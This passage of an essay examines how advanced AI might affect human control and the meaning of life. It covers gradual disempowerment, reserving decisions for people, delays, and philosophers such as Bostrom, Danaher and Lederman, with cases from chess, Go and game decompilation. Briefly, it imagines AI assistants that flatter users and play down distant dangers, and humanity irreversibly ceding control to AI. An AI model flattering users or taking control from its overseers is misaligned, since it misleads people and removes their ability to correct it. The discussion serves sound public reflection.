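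Klein asks whether the trade would be worth it even then. He imagines offering Americans a red button that would make China far more powerful than every other country. In return, Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than they have ever had, but they could never take control back. Klein argues that AI plays China's role in many hopeful visions of the future.

Many Americans would presumably refuse, partly because they would expect China to put its own interests first. An AI that was aligned with them wouldn't give them that reason. But because the button works only once, they would have to be sure before pressing it that the AI was aligned and would stay aligned. Klein himself thinks people are more likely to lose control through many small decisions, none of which looks like handing over control.

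Much therefore depends on whether people would choose truthful advisers and listen to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that customers in an open market will prefer honest models. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a world where about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, yet most people choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and the minority who insist on the truth keeps shrinking. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude fit this scenario better, but a quick rating is a poor guide to which adviser someone would choose for ten years.

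### Resistance

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people noticing what is happening to them, forming movements, going on strike and voting. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

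Expectations can also change events before the technology arrives. If customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which may make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might provoke a major conflict over it while they still have power. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a "social singularity".

Some mathematicians have resisted by pledging not to work with AI companies, although OpenAI continued to publish proofs. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect more resistance, but doesn't show that it would be strong enough to work. A country that resists alone may fall behind its rivals. Resistance is more likely to work early, while employers still need workers, but fewer people may see a reason for it then.

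### An advocate for everyone

One remedy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is to give everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Someone with a full-time job is unlikely to read a 900-page report on a plan to clear the local forest. Her AI could read it overnight, tell her which parts matter to her and draft an objection. Planning authorities would then also hear from many people who can't afford lawyers.

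A resident's AI advocate would have to represent her view accurately, and she could help by approving a short summary before it sent anything. But if 50,000 residents' advocates each sent an objection, an official who spent five minutes on each would need about two years of full-time work. The authority would probably use an AI to read them, so AI systems would be both writing and reading the accounts of what residents want. It could instead ask residents to vote on a few clear options, so that people could count the votes and understand the result.

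AI advocates could also make some inequalities worse. People with better models got better deals in Anthropic's office market without the others noticing, and the same could happen in politics. If three companies supplied all the advocates, a slight bias in one company's advocates could shift millions of people's demands at once. Officials may also ignore an advocate, however well it argues, if they no longer need the people it speaks for.

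### Decisions reserved for people

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He added that the world already knows many of the right ethical principles and needs institutions to put them into practice.

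A law that requires a human signature can achieve very little by itself. A judge who has to approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The judge needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the AI, and the freedom to disagree without being punished. Courts could add a few recommendations they know to be wrong to test whether judges catch them, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

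Governments could choose which decisions to reserve for people according to how hard they are to undo. If an AI times traffic lights badly, it can correct the timing the next day. A constitution for a world government, or a permanent claim to the resources of the Solar System, might last for centuries, so people have more reason to insist on making those decisions themselves.

Reserving military decisions for people is difficult because an army that waits for people to decide may lose to one that doesn't. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping to this statement, which also doesn't cover the many smaller decisions that could lead to a nuclear crisis.

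### Buying time

A compulsory delay could give people time to consider a decision before it takes effect. Public debate takes weeks or months, so the five-second pause that helped to stop the flash crash would be far too short. But if technology advances ten times faster than it used to, waiting 90 days would be like waiting two and a half years at the old rate. Delays therefore suit irreversible decisions, such as sending the first probes to settle other stars, but not urgent ones, such as how to respond to an epidemic.

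MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss slowing AI progress as a whole. Governments could require tests before companies release new models, though a country that did this alone might let its rivals take the lead. A country with a large lead could pause without falling behind when progress became dangerously fast. They suggest agreeing in advance on a clear signal that the fastest period has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise people might keep delaying action because each new advance looked small.

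Their most surprising suggestion is to start the acceleration sooner. If researchers find better algorithms now, fewer easy improvements will remain for AIs to discover all at once, so progress may be slower at its peak. But the dangerous period would also begin sooner, which is a drawback if people aren't ready.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a government that knows it has won has much less reason to share. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything.

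## Whether life keeps its meaning when machines do everything sooner and better

Suppose governments keep such promises, so that everyone has a share of the wealth, people keep real control over public decisions, and AI does what they want. Elena, an imaginary biologist, would still have a problem. She wants to spend ten years looking for a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a year, and a machine could find it in an afternoon.

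If the machine will find the cure whatever Elena does, her ten years of work make no difference to any patient. If it will look for the cure only when somebody asks, she could still find it herself, but 10,000 people would die in the meantime, so she ought to ask. Either way, the need for a cure gives her no reason to do the work herself. The worry is that the same would become true of almost everything people do.

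Being replaceable isn't enough to cause the problem. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott got there about a month later, so without Amundsen the pole would still have been reached within weeks. Yet hardly anyone thinks Amundsen's expedition was pointless. Most doctors are replaceable too, since a hospital that loses one can usually hire another. Elena's situation is different because the hospital still needs a doctor, while nobody needs a human to do her work.

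A universal income could replace Elena's salary, she might enjoy the free time, and her neighbours might still admire her. Philosophers usually treat meaning as separate from all of these. *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, 2023) describes a consensus that meaning is good in itself, comes in degrees, and differs from happiness and moral rightness. The usual example is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its user constant pleasure. Someone could spend a happy lifetime in it, but it is hard to call that life meaningful.

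Philosophers disagree about where meaning comes from. Subjectivists think it depends on what a person cares about, so machines threaten it only if people stop caring about what they do. Objectivists think some activities are worth more than others, whatever anyone feels. They would say Sisyphus, who has to roll a stone up a hill forever, has a meaningless life even if he enjoys it. If they are right, people in an automated world could feel fulfilled and wrongly believe that their lives have meaning.

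*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares surveys of how satisfying and meaningful people find their jobs with estimates of how easily machines could do them. In the 2013 data, the most automatable jobs tended to be the least rewarding, consistent with the old hope that machines would take the dull jobs and leave the rewarding ones. That pattern was gone in the 2023 data, because generative AI could also do parts of the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives. These are estimates of what machines could do, so they don't show that anyone has lost a rewarding job.

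### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort has no practical use. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. He says they give a life its shape, and that without them people might turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

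In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks a society could cope by developing a culture of leisure, in which people learn to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. They could still get fit, learn Italian and bring up their children.

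Under deep redundancy, exercise, study and parenting lose their practical point as well. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles during sleep, and brain editing could let someone speak Italian without studying it. Arena magazine describes a more uncomfortable example from Bostrom, an AI nanny that is better for a child than the child's own parents. A father who insisted on doing the bedtime routine himself would be putting his own wishes before his daughter's interests.

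Bostrom looks for value that would survive even if machines did everything sooner and better, and The Independent describes his answer as "five rings of defence". The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. The second is what he calls experience texture, such as delight in something beautiful or true, and the third is activities worth doing for their own sake.

Any goal that restricts how it may be reached can also provide artificial purpose, because a machine that ignores the restriction does not achieve the goal. For example, a golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole using only a club, so a robot that dropped the ball in by hand would not achieve it.

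The last ring consists of purposes that come from other people. However well an AI writes or plays, it can't satisfy a bride who wants her brother to write a wedding speech or an audience that wants a human violinist. Bostrom expects traditions and the memory of ancestors to supply many more such purposes. He calls these "quiet values" and compares them to stars, which people can't see until the sun goes down.

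In *Book Review*, a review of the book, Scott Alexander finds some of these purposes gimmicky. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a real reason to climb it. The wedding speech is more convincing because the bride didn't ask for it just to give her brother something to do. But such purposes last only as long as people want things from each other, and people may want less from each other if AI companions are better company.

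Alexander also doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. There would be little reason to hold a weightlifting competition if a computer could predict from each lifter's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years. He likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls can die. Somebody would have to decide whether rescuers may save a climber who changes their mind, and Alexander notes that arguing about such questions could give people something meaningful to do.

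The hardest objection for Bostrom to answer comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires a person to produce something of value in the world. Nobody could do that under deep redundancy. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more time for it. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh lost meaning against gains in pleasure and beauty, so readers can't tell whether the trade is worthwhile. Nguyen's view of art supports Bostrom here, because a listener's half hour with a string quartet keeps its value even if a machine has already judged the piece. That view helps much less in Elena's case, because she wanted to cure people rather than appreciate a cure.

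### Danaher's case for games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that society should hurry to automate it. In a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, he accepts that many people love their jobs but objects to the system of work. He argues that it makes sense for each person to take a job, but that when everyone does so, the result is insecure contracts, domineering employers and lives spent proving one's usefulness.

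Danaher sees a paradox in his proposal. Machines good enough to abolish boring work would also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which people find meaningful. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but he thinks this might fail, and if it succeeded, it might draw them back into work. He would rather people withdrew into games and virtual worlds, with plenty of time for family and friends.

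Danaher takes his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A game has a goal, rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, and players who accept the rules for the sake of playing. Chess fits, and so does climbing a mountain that has a cable car. He adds that a game serves no larger purpose, although the friendships and skills people gain from it are real. By this definition, a blacksmith who forges swords by hand would be playing a game if nobody paid for the swords.

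Danaher's argument is strongest on craft. A cabinetmaker who has to sell cupboards may use thinner wood and hurry the joints, while one with a guaranteed income can take as much care as the work deserves. Danaher also draws on Hannah Arendt, who ranked acting freely among other people above the labour of staying alive. He defends idleness because people who don't have to please an employer can live more by their own choices.

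However, customers can improve a craft as well as spoil it. A chairmaker learns that a leg is weak when a customer sits in the chair. If nobody needs the chair, the maker has to set all the standards, and only some people do that well. Chess players have less trouble with this because their opponents exploit their mistakes.

The obvious objection is that a life of games is poorer than one spent helping people. Danaher answers that no one can rank whole ways of living so neatly, and that people may have a duty to let machines take over anyway. For example, it is wrong to insist on driving if self-driving cars kill fewer pedestrians. Such a duty is a good reason for Elena to hand her research to the machine, but it is no reason to think her life would be as good afterwards.

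Danaher's theory of meaning makes the objection harder to answer. As Cea and colleagues describe it, a meaningful life must satisfy the person living it and make a positive difference to the world through goodness, truth or beauty. Games that serve no larger purpose can hardly add to goodness or truth. Danaher thought machines were least likely to cut people off from beauty, but he wrote before machines could produce pictures and stories that people often prefer to human ones. People could still make beautiful things, but their work would no longer be needed.

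Cea and colleagues reject the virtual version of Danaher's utopia for other reasons. They draw on *buen vivir* ("good living"), a philosophy rooted in Latin American indigenous cultures, and argue that life in virtual worlds would add to environmental damage, make friendships depend on technology and separate people from nature. These are problems with headsets and data centres more than with games, since a village football league, for example, avoids all three.

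### Lederman's grief

In the 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes a dread of automation that he has felt about once a week since ChatGPT came out. He asks whether this dread reflects a real loss to humanity or only his own upbringing, and he examines each thing he is afraid of losing.

Lederman begins with discovery. As a child he admired explorers and scientists, and if machines discover everything first, lives like Amundsen's become impossible. But he concludes that being first isn't what matters. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think less of Fleming's life, because his discovery still saved people.

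The example works because the alien kept the penicillin to itself. A machine that had already put it in every pharmacy would have taken away Fleming's chance to save anyone. Lederman discusses that loss separately, under the name of service. He believes meeting other people's needs makes one's own life better, and that the end of such work would be a loss for humanity. But he rejects the view, which he finds in the young Karl Marx, that nothing could make up for it.

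One of Lederman's reasons is that most work is much worse than philosophers imagine. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had left a factory job in Sichuan and cycled to Tibet, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", and huge numbers of overworked young Chinese people agreed with it. Lederman's other reason is moral. He thinks it is a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

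That is a fair reply to anyone who would keep the disease, but a more careful pessimist can be glad it is gone and still believe that the lives that follow have less meaning. Lederman largely accepts this, and compares his feeling to what he saw in Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and a name for every short stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people no longer speak the dialects. Their grandparents mourn the loss, but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

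Lederman's deepest fear, which has little to do with jobs, is that he will lose his part in something larger than himself. He isn't a star in his field, but he understands enough of science and art to feel that he belongs to a shared effort. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he worries that people will understand a superintelligence no better than cockroaches understand people. The mathematicians who could learn almost nothing from the Navier-Stokes proof have already experienced a little of this. Games wouldn't replace his sense of taking part in a shared effort.

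He still expects the gains to outweigh the losses. People would have love, friendship, extraordinary art and perhaps a view from Olympus Mons on Mars. They could pursue difficult projects they chose themselves, shape their own characters, and try to understand truths that machines had found first. He admits that none of this comforts him, because he grew up believing that the prize goes to whoever gets there first, but he thinks his children's generation will manage well.

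Jason Polak, one of Lederman's readers, objected that most people can't build a life around hobbies and that only a sheltered academic would think they can. Lederman replied that academics may be unusually bad at it because they love their jobs so much, but neither offered any evidence.

### Being a cause

Gervet sets out the pessimists' view in *Does meaning require authorship?* Many people find meaning in causing good things to happen, and on this view enjoying the results isn't a substitute. A doctor wants to save lives, which is different from wanting to live in a country where few people die. If AI comes to shape most of history, people will mostly watch it happen, and Gervet asks whether that would be enough for them.

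If meaning depends on making a difference, a small difference is plausibly enough, such as a bus driver getting forty people to work or teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle. If it required shaping history, hardly anyone would have it now, including most scientists. Deep redundancy would threaten even these small contributions, although the daughter might still want her father to be the one who teaches her.

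It is also plausible for humanity as a whole. A person with no influence over history can still care that people are deciding its course, much as Lederman does about science. If so, a government that takes AI advice but leaves the major decisions to voters protects some of the meaning in their lives as well as their autonomy.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports Gregory Conti's fear that AI could undermine how people develop their abilities and find a vocation, which they do by trying to achieve something that matters. The essay answers that AI may make lazy people duller but could inspire ambitious ones to go further. That is true only as long as there is something further to achieve that machines haven't already done.

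In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that for decades people will be "drenched in meaning" to the point of exhaustion, because they will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI, from think tanks to governments. Like Narayanan, he points to how slowly electricity spread, and he doubts that AI can transform everything in a year or two. He also expects people to insist on settling some questions themselves, such as who has the right to govern, even if machines could argue them better.

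Cowen could be right about the next twenty years, but Bostrom is asking about the time after the rebuilding. Cowen's forecast also depends on people remaining the slowest and most necessary part of the process. If agents do most of the rebuilding, people may live through the upheaval without feeling that they brought it about.

### Why chess survived and decomp.dev didn't

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many of the players. The figures show that a game can stay popular after machines surpass its best players, but they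 aren't evidence that the machines made chess more popular.

Computers have changed the way people play chess. Polak complained that the world championship has become less interesting because top players spend so much time memorising lines that computers have worked out. Some players have turned to Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting positions, so memorised openings are of little use.

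Go players seem to have learned from superhuman programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After the programs appeared, players made markedly better decisions and began to try new moves more often. Playing better doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoy the game more.

Life clearly lost meaning for Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, when a machine surpassed him. He lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. Lederman quotes him as saying that losing "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing". He explained that even if he became number one, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. The rules of professional Go still kept machines out of his tournaments, but they were not enough alone to protect what he valued.

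Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have had a worse time. In matching decompilation, they write code that compiles into exactly the same program as the original game, which used to take years. Luke Street created the website decomp.dev in 2024 to bring these projects together and show how much of each game was finished. Watching the percentage rise helped people stay motivated.

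According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, AI models became noticeably better at decompiling games early in 2026, though people still had to clean up the results at considerable cost. Later models were cheaper and could work longer without help. In October Street announced that the site's public index and leaderboard would close, saying AI had helped turn decompilation into a "hollow numbers game". Gameliner's *Decompilatie website stopt*, a Dutch report, adds that existing projects will stay online for now but the site won't accept new ones.

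VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* reports that Street blames people who copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them, sometimes against the wishes of the people who started them. Others rushed out barely working PC versions of games while the hobbyists were still taking the code apart. Street doesn't blame AI itself, and thinks it can speed up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code. He said the hobby had always been mainly a form of research, for people who loved the games and wanted to know how they worked.

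Chess bans computer help, but a similar rule could hardly have protected the decompilers. Even if a project refuses AI contributions, its code is open to everyone, so it can't easily stop a stranger from copying the code and finishing it elsewhere. Street also thought that one hobbyist shouldn't have to decide which projects count as slop.

Valuing an activity for itself is not enough either. Many people who decompiled games valued the work that way, but players wanted the result so that they could run old games on new machines. Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* mentions a decompiled version of *Animal Crossing* that lets the calendar continue past 2030. Nobody else needs the result of a chess game between two strangers in this way, so nobody has a reason to have a machine finish it for them.

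A game's source code can also be completed for the first time only once, while chess players can start a new match every evening. What people lose to a machine therefore depends on their goal as well as the activity.

| Activity | A goal that survives superhuman machines | A goal that machines can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Beating this week's opponent | Being the strongest player there is |
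| Decompiling games | Understanding how a game works | Being the first to finish the code |
| Mathematics | Understanding a theorem | Being the first to prove it |
| Medicine | Sitting with a patient who wants company | Finding the cure |

This explains why Lee retired while millions of weaker players, who had never been the best in the world or expected to be, kept playing. It also supports Tao's advice to care less about being first. But a shared goal does a lot to keep a group together. Decompilers can still study old games on their own, but Street said AI users had broken the community.

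Elena's goal of curing a disease is the hardest to replace. She can't treat it as a game, because people would die while she worked slowly by hand.

### What happens to people without paid work

Danaher says that in basic income experiments so far, people who received money without conditions haven't become idle. In a large American trial, however, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found a small drop in work. They studied 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Most kept working, partly because $12,000 a year isn't enough to live on and they knew the payments would stop.

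David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish lottery winners earned less afterwards, by roughly $1,100 a year for every $100,000 they won. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that large prizes made Swedish players more satisfied with their lives for well over a decade, but had much smaller effects on their day-to-day happiness and mental health. Having money without needing to work evidently doesn't ruin most people. But the winners could still choose jobs in which others needed them, and most did.

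The Austrian village of Marienthal is the classic example of what can go wrong when people lose their work. After its textile factory closed around 1930, most families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and found that people did less even though they had more free time. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The villagers had also lost income and standing, so their apathy may have come more from poverty than from a lack of purpose.

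In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in the same municipality. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2023) found that participants became better off financially and in other ways, including social inclusion, though their physical health didn't change. Their higher incomes again make it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the work.

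In an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some refugees a simple job, gave others the same amount of money without a job, and compared both with a third group. Having a job improved people's mental well-being much more than the money alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is good evidence that work can give people something besides income, but weaker evidence that only work can, because the refugees had very little else to do.

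All of these people lived in a world that still needed human work. A lottery winner who gets bored can train as a nurse, and a job guarantee can offer work that a town wants done. If machines did everything better, a guaranteed job would be closer to one of Danaher's games, though the workers might not realize it.

A small experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues (2008) suggests that this would matter to people. They paid students to build Lego figures, offering slightly less for each successive figure. When the researchers set the finished figures aside, students built an average of 10.6 before stopping. When the researchers took each figure apart in front of them while they built the next, they built an average of 7.2. Both groups knew that nobody needed the figures, so people seem less willing to do even a pointless task when its result is immediately destroyed.

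The comparison is imperfect because a machine that does a job better doesn't destroy what a person has made. In a closer test, researchers would pay two groups to do the same useful task and tell only one of them that a computer could have finished it in a second. Even that would measure the reactions of people who grew up expecting others to need them, whereas Lederman's prediction is about people who never expected it, the oldest of whom are still children.
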